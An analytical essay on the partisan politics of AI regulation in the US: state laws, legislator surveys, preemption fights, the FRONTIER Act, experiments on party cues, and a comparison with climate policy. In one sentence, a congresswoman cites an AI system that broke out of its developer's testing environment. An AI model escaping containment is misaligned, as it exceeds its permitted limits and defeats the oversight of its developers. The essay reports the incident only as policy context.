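One factor in whether lawmakers divide by party is how supporters define the problem. In 2019, Idaho considered a bill on software that helps judges decide whether to release defendants before trial. The bill originally required proof that the software was free of bias, and opponents said racial bias wasn't a real problem. Its Republican sponsor dropped that requirement and argued that the public should at least be able to see how the software worked. Idaho's heavily Republican legislature then passed the bill unanimously.

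The choice of policy tool can also divide the parties. In 2019, Illinois passed a law with support from both parties that required employers to tell job applicants when AI would analyze their video interviews and to get their consent. Two years later, legislators proposed that companies relying only on AI to choose whom to interview should report applicants' race and ethnicity to the state. A small group of Republicans voted against the proposal, even though it had no means of enforcement.

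Who takes part also matters, because Republicans tend to give more weight to companies' advice. Disputes between companies and civil rights groups therefore often divide the parties. But companies sometimes want regulation. The Idaho bill's strongest supporters included a trade group for bail insurers, whose business would shrink if software led judges to release more people without bail.

Lawmakers tend to treat a new subject as part of a policy field they already know, such as policing or insurance, and they bring along that field's alliances and quarrels. Because AI touches so many fields, a bill's supporters have some choice about which one to place it in, which Jacobson and colleagues call "subsystem shopping." In Idaho, supporters talked about the government's use of technology in general, which kept the bill away from older arguments about crime.

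### Two Colorado bills

Colorado passed two AI laws in consecutive years, one on a party-line vote and one with support from both parties.

| | Insurance, 2021 | Facial recognition, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Main requirement | Insurers test their own systems for discrimination and report the results | Police and public schools stop buying the technology while the state writes rules |
| Problem under debate | Discrimination, especially by race | Discrimination, among several other concerns |
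| Witnesses against, or seeking major changes | 10 insurance associations, two chambers of commerce, two insurance agents | An industry association and Clearview AI, a facial recognition company |
| Main witnesses in favor | 12 civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups | Six academics |
| Vote | Party line | Republicans divided |

The 2022 law was stricter. It stopped purchases, while the insurance law relied on companies to test themselves and had no enforcement. So a strict rule doesn't always lose Republican support.

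Jacobson and colleagues think the academics may help explain the difference. No academic had testified on the insurance bill, and legislators of both parties said they were willing to hear from academics on AI's ethical risks. But the bills also differed in other ways. The 2022 bill restricted the government instead of private business. Colorado's association of police chiefs favored a pause, so the technology's users weren't united against the bill. Clearview, founded in 2017, had much less lobbying experience than the insurers. With only two bills, nobody can tell which of these differences won over the Republicans.

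The comparison still helps in thinking about the AI super PACs. The researchers expected AI developers to become better organized, and Leading the Future has united some of the largest investors behind one position. That makes the politics of AI safety look more like the insurance fight. Anthropic's support for safety laws makes the resemblance weaker, because Republicans who consult businesses now hear two positions. That support may matter more in legislative hearings than Anthropic's money does in elections.

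Laws on frontier models also avoid some of the issues that have divided the parties before. The RAISE Act addresses catastrophes, a problem not associated with either party, and mostly requires disclosure, which Republicans had accepted in Idaho and Illinois. But the White House's complaints about "woke" state laws revive the kind of dispute that divided legislators in Colorado.

### What state legislators wanted before ChatGPT

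Jacobson and colleagues emailed a survey to 7,355 state legislators in December 2021. Only 129 offices answered, a response rate just under 2%. In both parties, most respondents thought it better to start regulating AI than to wait. Support for legislation requiring companies to assess the risks of certain products was also similar in both parties, but only 45% of respondents overall backed it.

The parties differed more over how much power the government should have. Sixty-seven percent of Democrats supported formal regulation, compared with 38% of Republicans. Another 53% of Republicans wanted the government only to monitor companies and offer incentives, and 8% wanted to let companies regulate themselves.

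Republican and Democratic legislators differed most over whose advice policymakers should listen to. When asked to rank seven groups, Republicans placed private companies one standard deviation higher than Democrats did. That is a wide gap, since a standard deviation is roughly the typical distance between one legislator's answer and the average. The gap supports the view that companies have easier access to Republican politics, but it can't show that they changed anyone's mind.

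The survey was small, with about 43 Democrats and 84 Republicans. If they had been a random sample, the margin of error on the 29-point gap over formal regulation would have been:

1.96 × √(0.67 × 0.33 ÷ 43 + 0.38 × 0.62 ÷ 84) ≈ 0.17, or 17 points

The real gap could therefore have been between 12 and 46 points. A survey this size could also easily miss a real gap of 10 points, which weakens the findings of agreement. Legislators who answer an email about AI may be unusually interested in the subject.

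The case studies cover only bills that became law, so they leave out any that failed because the parties divided. All the evidence also comes from before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In that earlier period, legislators were thinking about hiring software and facial recognition, not AI systems that might escape human control.

### Democratic states have moved first

The political scientist Chinnu Parinandi and his coauthors collected 181 state AI bills from 2018 to 2022 and studied how individual legislators voted. In an interview for the Niskanen Center's *Making AI policy* (2025), Parinandi said Democrats were more likely to support bills that protected the public, such as a ban on software that rejects job applicants because of their names. He found no clear difference between the parties on other bills, many of which were meant to attract investment. A frontier safety law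 would also protect the public, so Republican support for one is more surprising than Republican support for AI bills in general.

Later bills came disproportionately from Democratic states. *Why AI policy thrives in some states and fades in others* (Denford, Dawson and colleagues, 2026) examined 385 state bills from January 2023 to October 2025 to find which combinations of conditions were associated with many bills or few. Two combinations were associated with many bills: a younger population with Democratic-leaning voters, and high incomes with a Democratic governor. A Republican-leaning electorate was by itself associated with few.

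Their count covers AI bills of every kind, including those that never came to a vote. A few legislators can introduce a lot of bills, so the total doesn't show how the rest of their party would vote. Still, the states with frontier safety laws fit the pattern. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the center-right American Enterprise Institute, compares the laws of California, New York and Illinois, all of which have Democratic governors and legislatures.

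Some Republican legislators voted for these laws. New York's Senate passed the original RAISE Act by 58 votes to 1 in June 2025, so at most one Republican senator voted against it. Assembly Republicans split almost evenly. California's SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed that September, is a weaker test of Republican support, because Democrats hold more than two-thirds of both chambers and didn't need Republican votes.

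New York's vote came two months before Leading the Future launched, and the final act is weaker than the bill those senators approved. The vote shows that Republicans could support an AI safety law when they had little reason to expect punishment for it, but it is harder to know whether they would do so now.

### The fight over state laws

Republicans first divided openly over whether to preempt state AI laws. In May 2025, the House passed Trump's tax and spending bill, which included a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, by 215 to 214 with no Democratic votes. The vote is weak evidence of a partisan split on AI because the bill also covered taxes, health care and much else. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene voted for it and later said she hadn't known the moratorium was in it.

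The Senate voted separately on the moratorium in July 2025 and removed it, 99 to 1. Republicans held 53 seats, so at least 52 of them voted against a policy that House Republicans had just passed. But the vote exaggerates how many senators disliked the idea. Ted Cruz of Texas, who had led the effort to pass the moratorium, voted to remove it once a compromise with Marsha Blackburn had collapsed and defeat was certain. Few Republicans were willing to defend the moratorium on the record, but that does not mean all 99 senators wanted states to regulate AI.

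Trump then tried to achieve something similar without Congress. On December 11, 2025, he ordered the attorney general to challenge state laws that the administration thought would hold back American AI, as Denford and colleagues describe. In the same order, he threatened to withhold federal infrastructure money from states that didn't comply. A president can't repeal a state law, so the order relies on lawsuits and financial pressure.

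Some of the resistance came from Republican governors. Seventeen of them, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, had asked congressional leaders in June 2025 to drop the moratorium. Ron DeSantis of Florida argued that an executive order couldn't override state laws. In Utah, Doug Fiefia also resisted by refusing to drop his transparency bill.

A Republican who defends state laws doesn't necessarily want strict rules for frontier models. Many Republicans believe states should govern themselves, and a governor may care mostly about protecting children from chatbots. If Congress offered to let states keep that power, some opponents of preemption might stop caring whether New York can require safety plans from OpenAI.

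The Trump administration has been more willing to examine powerful AI models than to make companies delay them. In early June 2026, Trump signed an order creating voluntary reviews of new frontier models by federal agencies, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The largest group of Republican state legislators had wanted something similar years earlier, with the government able to monitor companies without giving them orders. When the heads of leading AI companies asked for a slower pace in September 2026, Trump dismissed the danger.

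### Bipartisan bills in Congress

Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan drafted the main attempt at a federal compromise, the Great American AI Act, and released it in June 2026 with two more members of each party. The draft would have suspended state laws on AI development for three years.

In the draft, Obernolte, who had supported the 2025 moratorium, accepted substantial federal rules, and Trahan, who had wanted stronger oversight, accepted limits on the states. LawAI, a legal research institute, called the draft a true compromise, "which means that everyone hates it." It thought Congress should reject the draft but pass a similar bill with narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers.

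Objections to the draft of a bipartisan AI regulation bill didn't follow party lines. Groups representing industry, civil society and labor all opposed it, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). A company might object to audits while a union might object to losing state laws, so the number of opponents doesn't show how many people wanted stronger safety rules.

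In July, the same six members introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. It would require developers of the most advanced models to manage their risks, report incidents and undergo independent audits, with duties that depend on the developer's size. Rep. Lori Trahan's office says the new bill would override state rules only on the catastrophic risks that the federal framework covers. States would keep their authority over child safety, privacy, consumer protection and their own purchases of AI. These limits persuaded Public Knowledge, a technology policy group that had criticized the draft, to support the bill.

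Even the narrower preemption would override much of what the RAISE Act and SB 53 do for AI safety, because both laws address catastrophic risk. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which had run ads against Trahan over the earlier draft, objects to this in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*. It also objects to the lack of any way for whistleblowers to report violations.

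The bill's sponsors agreed on its text but described its purpose differently in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from the office of Rep. Jay Obernolte. Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican, liked that it spared smaller companies "unnecessary federal red tape." Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, called the situation "a four-alarm fire" and the bill "only the first step." Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, also stressed the risks, pointing to an AI system that had broken out of its developer's testing environment that week. She wanted companies to disclose such incidents.

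Jacobson and colleagues warned about this kind of agreement, calling it "pseudo-consensus." Republicans may accept a light rule because they hope it will prevent a heavier one, while Democrats accept it as a first step. The two sides can then pass a first law together and divide over the second. Houchin's reaction suggests they could avoid that split, since a serious incident might persuade some Republicans to go further. But members who see the FRONTIER Act as a limit on regulation will have good reason to stop at that law.

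None of this has yet led to a vote by the full House. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported on September 17 that none of the 11 had reached the floor. The House had passed a bill the day before on how utilities charge data centers for power, so it had time for at least one AI-related bill. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* page lists the act as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

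House leaders decide which bills get a vote, and they have a reason to block bills that would divide their own members. Blocking a bill spares those members from choosing between the president and their voters. It also leaves no record of how they would have voted, which makes party divisions difficult to measure.

Lawmakers have kept looking for partners in the other party. Just over two weeks after the midterms, the Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and the Republican Celeste Maloy published an outline for AI safety legislation. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) presents the proposal as a major change. Maloy is from Utah, as are Fiefia and Public First's Chris Stewart. A few Republicans from one state don't prove that the party is open to such laws, but they are some evidence that Republican support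 extends beyond one negotiation.

### Sanders and Bannon at the same event

Some of the strongest opposition to AI companies comes from politicians and activists far from the center of either party. On September 15, 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, both appeared at the Pro-Human Assembly in Washington. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against extreme risks from AI, hosted the event. *What Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon Have in Common* (Janssen, 2026) found a real desire to confront the industry but little clarity about what the participants would do together.

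Speakers at a conference on AI risk attacked the industry's election spending. Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, criticized the super PAC network Leading the Future by name, and Sanders told the heads of AI companies to "stop pouring hundreds of millions of dollars into super PACs." Alex Bores, the network's best-known target, also spoke. The speeches support the view that industry money can unite the industry's opponents, although people who attend such a conference are hardly typical of either party.

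The participants agreed less about policy. Casar wanted to ban any AI system too powerful for humans to control and was preparing a bill with Sanders to prohibit superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Janssen thought the House members' speeches showed how divided Congress was about what to do. People who share a dislike of wealthy technology executives can still disagree about whether to audit their models or ban them. Sanders and Bannon are also likely to disagree sharply about who should enforce the rules.

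A letter that ARI (2026) published the next day was more specific. It asked Senate leaders for binding safety standards set by the government, compulsory independent audits and continued freedom for states to go further. The signers included Common Cause and Public Citizen, which often fight Republicans over money in politics, and the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative group. This alliance is broader than most AI bills have had, but its members are organizations, which, unlike lawmakers, don't have to explain a vote to Trump or face a primary.

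### Are officials more divided than voters?

In 2022, local officials were more divided over AI regulation than voters are now, but the gap closed quickly. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports surveys of 524 elected county, city and township officials in spring 2022 and 504 a year later, after ChatGPT's release. The state legislators in the table are from Jacobson and colleagues' survey.

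| Officials | Statement they supported | Democrats | Republicans | Party gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State legislators, 2021–22 | Government should formally regulate AI | 67% | 38% | 29 |
| Local officials, 2022 | AI should be regulated | 75% | 43% | 32 |
| Local officials, 2023 | AI should be regulated | 84% | 68% | 16 |

Republican support rose 25 points in a year, and the party gap halved. The share of officials who expected AI's overall effect by the end of the century to be negative also rose, from 35% in 2022 to 55% in 2023. The researchers can't prove that ChatGPT caused either change, but a sudden advance in the technology could plausibly have moved both parties in the same direction.

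Before the industry's super PACs existed, Democratic and Republican officials gave similar answers about most of AI's likely harms and benefits, but Democrats were more supportive of specific policies. Many of those policies, such as higher corporate taxes and a stronger social safety net, would divide the parties with or without AI. But Democrats were also more supportive of regulation to ensure that AI systems are safe, robust and fair, which 72% of all the officials surveyed favored.

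These figures are out of date. In 2023, Joe Biden was president, and a Republican official could call for AI regulation without contradicting the party's leader. Trump's return may have reversed some of the change, while more capable models and the incidents of 2026 may have added to it. The governors' letter and the Republican sponsors of federal bills show that some Republicans still supported rules, but not how common that support is among the thousands of Republicans in office.

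National leaders are more divided than voters over basic AI safety rules. In 2026 polls, majorities of both parties wanted companies to test their models, and many Republicans thought the government had done too little. But Trump has used federal power against states that require more of developers.

Other lawmakers seem to fall somewhere in between. They share many of the voters' worries, and some Republicans have acted on them even though it hurt them politically. They are also closer to companies and party leaders than voters are, and some of their apparent division may come from having to choose a particular law. A voter can favor both testing and innovation in a poll, but a member of Congress has to decide whether an auditor may examine a company's unreleased model and whether New York may require more.

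A recorded House vote on the FRONTIER Act would give the best evidence so far, especially if Trump opposed the bill. Republicans who voted for it would then be breaking with him, and researchers could check whether those who voted against it had received the industry's support.

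## Whether voters take their cue from companies or from party leaders

In experiments, people often change their opinion of a policy when they learn which politicians support it. They also follow their own party less closely when they hear that companies paid for its position. Most of this research concerns older subjects such as welfare and taxes. Nobody seems to have tested whether voters follow a party leader or AI companies when the two disagree about an AI safety bill.

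### Separating the message from the messenger

Ordinary polls can't show whether Republican voters warmed to AI because Trump praised it. *Support for AI Development* (2024), a project that tracks American opinion daily, found that Republican support for developing AI overtook Democratic support in December 2024, the month after Republicans won the presidency and Congress. Those Republicans may have copied their leaders, but the project suggests instead that people are more comfortable with a powerful new technology when their own party is in power, which could happen without any signal from a politician.

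*What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) has a similar problem. Supporters of the Democratic Party and of Germany's Greens were more likely than other parties' supporters to want safeguards on what AI systems produce. This matched what their parties' politicians said, but some supporters may have chosen their party because they already held views like these.

Random assignment avoids this problem. Researchers describe the same bill to everyone and randomly choose who also reads that a particular politician or company opposes it. The groups should then be alike on average in everything else, so if support differs by more than chance would produce, the extra sentence caused the difference. A control group reads only the description of the bill. Comparing the other groups with this one shows whether people moved toward the opponent's position or away from it.

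### Following one party and rejecting the other

In *Party Over Policy* (2003), the psychologist Geoffrey Cohen gave strongly liberal and strongly conservative students a made-up newspaper report about a state welfare plan. One version of the plan gave a family with one child almost $800 a month for up to eight years and a guaranteed job afterward, while the other gave the family $250 a month for a year and a half. The report said either that 95% of House Democrats and 10% of House Republicans supported the plan, or the reverse. Cohen analyzed the answers of 72 students, who rated the plan from 1 (extremely opposed) to 7 (extremely in favor).

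| Average rating | Democrats supported the plan | Republicans supported the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal students | 5.5 | 3.2 |
| Conservative students | 2.7 | 5.5 |

Liberals and conservatives split the same way over the generous plan as over the harsh one. Yet when Cohen asked what had shaped their opinions, the students rated the influence of the plan's details at 5.7 out of 7 and that of the typical Democrat's or Republican's views at only 3.3. People who follow their party can sincerely believe that they judged the policy for themselves, so asking Republicans whether Trump has influenced them on AI wouldn't reveal much.

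Cohen chose students with strong political views and gave them a report describing two nearly unanimous parties. Politicians have not divided that way over AI safety. This first study also always paired one party's support with the other's opposition, so a conservative who disliked the Democrats' plan might have been following Republicans or rejecting Democrats.

Political scientist Stephen Nicholson tested the effects of endorsements from voters' own party and from the other party separately during the 2008 presidential campaign. Barack Obama and John McCain had taken the same position on parts of immigration reform and housing foreclosures, so Nicholson could truthfully attribute each policy to either man. He reports in AJPS's *Polarizing cues voicing an opinion to oppose the other side* (2014) that people were no more likely to support a policy when their own party's candidate backed it,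 but were more likely to oppose it when the other party's candidate did. Nicholson's original article, *Polarizing Cues* (2012), describes a similar result for President George W. Bush, whose endorsement made Democrats less supportive without making Republicans more supportive. Party labels, unlike named politicians, did not have this effect.

Other researchers have found that people follow their own leaders. According to *Does issue importance attenuate partisan cuetaking*, Michael Barber and Jeremy Pope showed in 2019 that people moved in either a liberal or a conservative direction when they learned the president's position. The effect was stronger for Trump, but they also found one among Democrats for Obama.

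The difference may come from how familiar the policy was. Americans had argued about immigration for years before 2008, whereas Cohen's welfare plan was new to its readers. Cohen expected party influence to be strongest when a policy's merits are ambiguous and people think their party is relevant to it. Few voters know what an AI safety bill contains, so its merits are ambiguous to most of them. They may not yet think their party is relevant, since many trust neither party on AI.

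If Nicholson's result applies to AI, Trump's opposition to safety rules could widen the party gap by increasing Democrats' support for them, even if no Republican changed their mind. A Democrat who championed the rules could likewise reduce Republicans' support. That possibility counts against the argument in the LessWrong post on polarization that a politician who adopts a popular policy doesn't reduce support for it.

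Cohen also found an effect he hadn't predicted. When Republicans supported the plan, students of both kinds rated the generous version 4.9 and the harsh version 3.7. Democrats tended to be more persuasive when they backed the harsh version, though this effect was weaker. People seem to give a party extra credit for supporting something out of character, so a Republican such as Mike Rogers might persuade more people than a Democrat could by calling for AI to slow down. This evidence is only suggestive, because the study was small and the Democratic half of the result could easily have been chance.

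### When the details of a policy matter

Ryan McKay and a colleague at Royal Holloway, University of London, found that clear information about a policy made people less likely to follow their party, according to NOMIS Foundation's *Policy over party* (2026). Encouraging people to think harder about politics made no measurable difference. This suggests that a campaign for AI safety would do better to explain what a bill requires than to urge voters to ignore their party.

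In *Partisan Influence in Suspicious Times* (2021), the political scientist Joshua Robison measured the effects of party endorsement and policy content in the same experiment. In September 2020, 1,027 Democrats and Republicans read about a change to state taxes. Their party's endorsement raised support by 12 points on a 100-point scale. A change that went against the party's usual position, such as higher income taxes for Republicans, got 14 points less support than one that fitted it. The content of the policy therefore mattered about as much as the endorsement.

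Most voters already know which party prefers lower income taxes. They have no such guide to whether a company should report an AI incident within three days or 15, so they may rely more on endorsements. In *How Elite Partisan Polarization Affects Public Opinion Formation*, Druckman, Peterson and Slothuus (2012) found in experiments on oil drilling and immigration that people relied more on their party's endorsement, and less on the strength of the arguments, when the parties were sharply divided. Republican politicians disagree with each other over AI, so Republican voters are probably freer to judge a bill on its merits than they would be if the party were united.

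### When companies pay for a party's position

Robison mainly wanted to know what happens when people learn that money may have bought their party's position. He ran three experiments in 2018 and 2019 with about 5,000 Democrats and Republicans recruited online. The first was about handing air traffic control to a private nonprofit, and the others were about state taxes. Some people read about the proposal with no mention of the parties. Others read that their own party supported it, and a third group also read that the party had received donations or lobbying from groups that would benefit.

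A party's endorsement alone raised support by about 8 points. The allegation cut that increase roughly in half. People who read it still expected nearly the same benefits from the tax change, but they were less willing to support it. They seem to have objected to how the party reached its position.

In the third experiment, Robison varied who had paid. When it was companies, the allegation reduced the effect of the endorsement by 12 points among Republicans and by 4 among Democrats, and the 4 points could have been chance. This is surprising, because Republicans in the same survey trusted companies more than Democrats did. The two reductions differ by 8 points, and their published margins of error (about 5.5 points for Republicans and 4.6 for Democrats) give a margin for that difference of:

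√(5.5² + 4.6²) ≈ 7 points

The difference between the parties is therefore barely statistically significant, and because Robison made several such comparisons, it could be due to chance. People also didn't consistently forgive their own side's allies, since money from labor unions made Democrats less willing to follow their party too.

The fourth experiment, from 2020, weakens the finding. The party's endorsement had an effect of 12 points without the allegation and 10 points with it, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Across all four experiments, though, the allegation halved the effect, from 8 points to 4.

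Chris Murphy and Michael Toscano have both claimed that the AI industry shaped Trump's policy. These results suggest that if Republicans believed this, Trump might have less influence over their views on AI. But they would have to hear it from someone they trust. In Robison's experiments, the allegation of industry influence came from a nonpartisan analyst or watchdog groups. Republicans could more easily dismiss it from Murphy, a Democratic senator.

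Learning about company donations had little effect on people who weren't told which party had taken the money. In the 2020 experiment, some people read only that companies had donated to legislators who backed the tax change. Their support for the change was 3 points lower than the control group's, a difference that could have been chance. This is the nearest Robison came to testing the effect of companies alone, and it doesn't suggest that voters automatically reject whatever an industry wants. But the companies in his experiments were unnamed and wanted a tax change, whereas AI companies are well known, widely distrusted and opposed to rules on their own products.

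Voters may care more about hidden money than about money itself. Robison cites several studies in which candidates who broke norms of donor transparency lost support, even among people who shared their politics. This could matter for the nonprofits in the AI fight that don't have to disclose their donors, but the studies measured support for candidates, not opinions about AI.

### What experiments on AI have found

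Politicians' statements about AI can change how much government action people want, at least for a short time. In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in the weeks before the 2024 American election. They preregistered the study, publishing their plan before they collected data. Some people read an optimistic, pessimistic or balanced statement about AI and automation from an invented politician, and a control group read none.

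| Change from the control group, in percentage points | Optimistic | Balanced | Pessimistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politicians should intervene on AI and automation | −2.6 | +4.0 | +6.7 |
| Willing to sign a petition on the subject | −3.0 | −3.5 | No clear change |

The pessimistic statement increased people's support for government action but not their willingness to act themselves. This fits the polls in which most people want AI rules but few rank AI among their top issues. About two months later, Battiston and colleagues resurveyed 2,991 of the same people and found no remaining effect on policy preferences. One statement is much less exposure than a season of advertising, but the result suggests that a super PAC would have to repeat its message for a long time.

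The effects didn't differ clearly by political ideology. The statements mostly moved people who had started with the opposite view, which brought opinion closer together. Battiston and colleagues conclude that politicizing AI reduces polarization, but the politician in their experiment had no party, and a statement from Trump or Obama might have a very different effect. The statements were also about jobs and the economy, not severe accidents or loss of control.

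Other experiments have changed the source as well as the message. Mitts and Raviv (2024), in *How Media Coverage and Elite Communication Shape Public Opinion on AI Regulation*, varied both in a preregistered experiment within a representative American survey, then measured support for regulating AI. Their messages covered racial bias, automation at work and the social effects of language models, so this experiment doesn't test catastrophic risk either. Calice, Bao and colleagues (2023), in *Polarized platforms?*, came closer to testing party cues. In a national experiment, they found that such cues shaped Americans' beliefs about bias in the algorithms that choose news on social media. Some politicians had already complained that platforms were biased against them, so people may have had a clearer idea of which side was theirs than they would on frontier AI.

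A story about AI can also portray a party as the wrongdoer. *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (2024) describes an experiment in which people read about deceptive uses of AI by either Democratic or Republican candidates. Among 1,477 participants who on average liked Republicans far more than Democrats, 41% agreed that the development and use of powerful AI systems should stop immediately for the time being. Republican voters are evidently not opposed to strict measures in principle, although well short of a majority supported this one.

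Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested how 10,800 people in the United States and Britain responded to warnings that AI could destroy humanity. The warnings made people more concerned about catastrophe without making them less concerned about immediate harms. That should reassure campaigners who fear that talk of extinction distracts from discrimination or fraud. The study doesn't show whether Republicans and Democrats would respond alike if a politician they disliked gave the warning.

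Information can change people's views of AI even when it contradicts what they already think. Margalit and Raviv randomly gave more than 1,500 workers a human or an AI "boss" that assigned their tasks, and followed them through three surveys. Having an AI boss didn't change workers' attitudes to the use of AI in public decisions, but reading about the technology did. Politicians and companies should be able to influence these opinions too, though the study didn't compare their influence.

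*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) examines which rules people prefer when nobody is named as supporting or opposing them. It reports a December 2025 survey of 14,239 people in seven countries, including 2,012 Americans. In a conjoint experiment, they chose between pairs of invented proposals whose features varied at random. Across the seven countries, people were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal when it put safety ahead of innovation. Since each choice was between two proposals, this means safety proposals won roughly 56% of the time and innovation proposals 44%. Americans also preferred safety, and they favored government authority over self-regulation by companies.

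In Lundgren and Tallberg's survey, neither left-right ideology nor trust in technology companies predicted support for regulation. If attitudes to the companies drove opinion about regulation, people who distrusted them should have wanted more of it. But this result combines seven countries, and left-right ideology is not loyalty to an American party. The proposals also concerned AI at work, in policing and in war, not the safety testing of frontier models.

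Beliefs about how AI will affect jobs and prices already seem to follow party lines. Borwein, Magistro, Alvarez and their colleagues asked 6,056 Americans and Canadians who would win and lose from AI. A large share expected it to harm consumers and replace workers, and these people preferred policies that delay job losses to policies that help workers adapt. The researchers conclude that politicians could easily exploit the existing divisions. *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) describes four groups of beliefs, ranging from enthusiasm to a sense of serious threat, and notes that people's views could still change with experience. The survey didn't randomly assign any messages, so it can't show whether parties shaped these beliefs or people formed them independently. A person could also expect AI to destroy jobs but have no view on what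 a developer should do about a model that helps make weapons.

*Trump voters in red states oppose AI accelerationism*, a survey report from the conservative Institute for Family Studies, reports that voters agreed more strongly with statements about AI by Pope Leo XIV and Senator Josh Hawley than with one by the investor Marc Andreessen. But each man's statement was different, so voters may have been responding to what was said rather than to who said it.

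### An experiment that would settle it

A direct test would describe the same AI safety bill to Republicans and Democrats and randomly assign each person to be told that AI companies oppose it, that a party leader opposes it, that both do, or nothing about who opposes it. No published experiment appears to have done this.

The RAISE Act would be a good bill to use because researchers could describe both opponents truthfully. Leading the Future attacked its sponsor, and the White House has named it among the state laws it objects to. The results would bear on three of the four views of industry opposition.

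| Result, compared with the group that reads nothing about opponents | What it would support |
|---|---|
| Company opposition lowers Republicans' support | The industry can divide voters by party directly |
| Company opposition raises support in both parties | Attacks unite voters against the industry |
| Trump's opposition lowers Republicans' support or raises Democrats' | Party leaders choose the sides |
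| Republicans turn against the bill only when both oppose it | The industry needs a party leader to carry its message |

Anton Leicht fears that campaigners provoke the opposition. Testing this would require a separate experiment in which some people read that a safety group with wealthy donors supports the bill.

The experiment would have to be fairly large. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, 72% of each party wanted companies to test AI before release. If support for the bill started at that level, an experiment with an 80% chance of detecting an 8-point effect, the size of Robison's party endorsement, would need this many people of each party in each group:

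2 × 0.72 × 0.28 × 2.8² ÷ 0.08² ≈ 494

The 2.8 combines the usual 5% significance threshold with the 80% chance of detection. With four groups and two parties, the total is about 4,000 people. Detecting an 8-point difference between the parties in how they respond would take about twice as many, because that comparison includes the sampling error of four groups instead of two.

The choice of company also matters. Axios reported that Republicans rate OpenAI much more highly than Democrats do, while the two parties rate Anthropic about the same, so responses to "AI companies" could depend on which company participants have in mind. Researchers could name the company to only some participants. They could also tell another group that Trump opposed the bill after AI investors donated to his side, which would repeat Robison's test with a real leader and a real industry.

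Many Republicans have already heard Trump dismiss AI's dangers, and reading it again may not change their answers. The experiment would then understate his influence, so researchers should ask beforehand what people know of his position. They should also survey the same people again some weeks later, because the effects Battiston and colleagues found disappeared within about two months.

Even a clear result would cover only the last step between the industry's money and public opinion. To find out whether investors had shaped Trump's position, researchers would have to study donations, appointments and the timing of his decisions.

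## Climate change, where industry opposition and party division came together

In 1997, about half of Democrats and half of Republicans told Gallup that the effects of global warming had already begun. By March 2026, 82% of Democrats and 28% of Republicans said so. Fossil fuel companies and conservative donors fought climate policy for most of those years, so climate change is often cited as a warning about what could happen to AI safety. But voters divided slowly and for more than one reason, and Republican politicians shifted well before voters did.

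### From Kyoto to the Tea Party

In 1989, oil, coal, car and electricity companies formed the Global Climate Coalition, which lobbied against limits on greenhouse gas emissions and cast doubt on the science behind them. Congress was then only moderately divided over the environment. *Naming the Problem* (Skocpol, 2013) measures the division with scores from the League of Conservation Voters, an environmental group that rates members of Congress from 0 to 100 by how often they vote its way. Democrats' average score was 29 points above Republicans' in 1990, 63.5 above in 2000 and 73.5 above in 2010. The league chooses which votes to count, and many have nothing to do with climate, but its choices are unlikely to explain why the gap more than doubled between 1990 and 2000.

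In July 1997, during this split, the Senate voted 95 to 0 for the Byrd-Hagel Resolution, which opposed any climate treaty that spared developing countries from limits or would seriously harm the American economy. The Kyoto Protocol, agreed that December, set limits only for richer countries. President Clinton's administration signed it but never asked the Senate to approve it, and George W. Bush abandoned it in 2001. Like the 99 to 1 vote on state AI laws in 2025, the Byrd-Hagel vote showed that senators could agree on what to reject even though they disagreed widely about what to do instead.

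Some Republicans still supported limits on emissions. Senators John McCain, a Republican, and Joe Lieberman, a Democrat, wrote bills to cap emissions, which won 43 Senate votes in 2003 and 38 in 2005. In June 2009, the House voted 219 to 212, with eight Republicans in favor, to pass a cap-and-trade bill, which would have limited total emissions and let companies buy and sell permits within that limit. The Senate's Democratic leader gave up on a matching bill in July 2010, when no Republican senator would support any version.

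By then, conservative protesters known as the Tea Party had spent more than a year campaigning against President Obama's plans. Americans for Prosperity encouraged them. The group opposes taxes and regulation and has funding from the billionaire brothers Charles and David Koch. In July 2008, it had started a "No Climate Tax Pledge", with the Republican senator Pat Roberts as the first signer, according to ThinkProgress' *What Would Happen If Candidates And Elected Officials Were Asked To Sign*. Signers promised not to back climate measures that raised government revenue without equal tax cuts. By 2013, 411 officeholders and politicians had signed, including a quarter of senators and more than a third of representatives, Grist reported.

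The table lists these events alongside the percentages of people who told Gallup that the effects of global warming had already begun. The figures up to 2016 come from *The Political Divide on Climate Change* (Dunlap, McCright and Yarosh, 2016), and the last row comes from Gallup's *Climate Change Concern Near Its High Point in U.S.*

| Poll | What had happened since the row above | Democrats | Republicans | Party gap |
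|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | Senate passes Byrd-Hagel | 52% | 48% | 4 |
| 2001 | Bush succeeds Clinton | 61% | 49% | 12 |
| 2004 | First McCain-Lieberman bill fails | 57% | 42% | 15 |
| 2006 | Second McCain-Lieberman bill fails | 70% | 45% | 25 |
| 2008 | Al Gore's climate film wins an Oscar | 76% | 42% | 34 |
| 2009 | Climate tax pledge begins; Obama wins | 68% | 32% | 36 |
| 2010 | House passes cap and trade; Tea Party protests | 70% | 29% | 41 |
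| 2011 | Republicans who accept climate science lose primaries | 63% | 35% | 28 |
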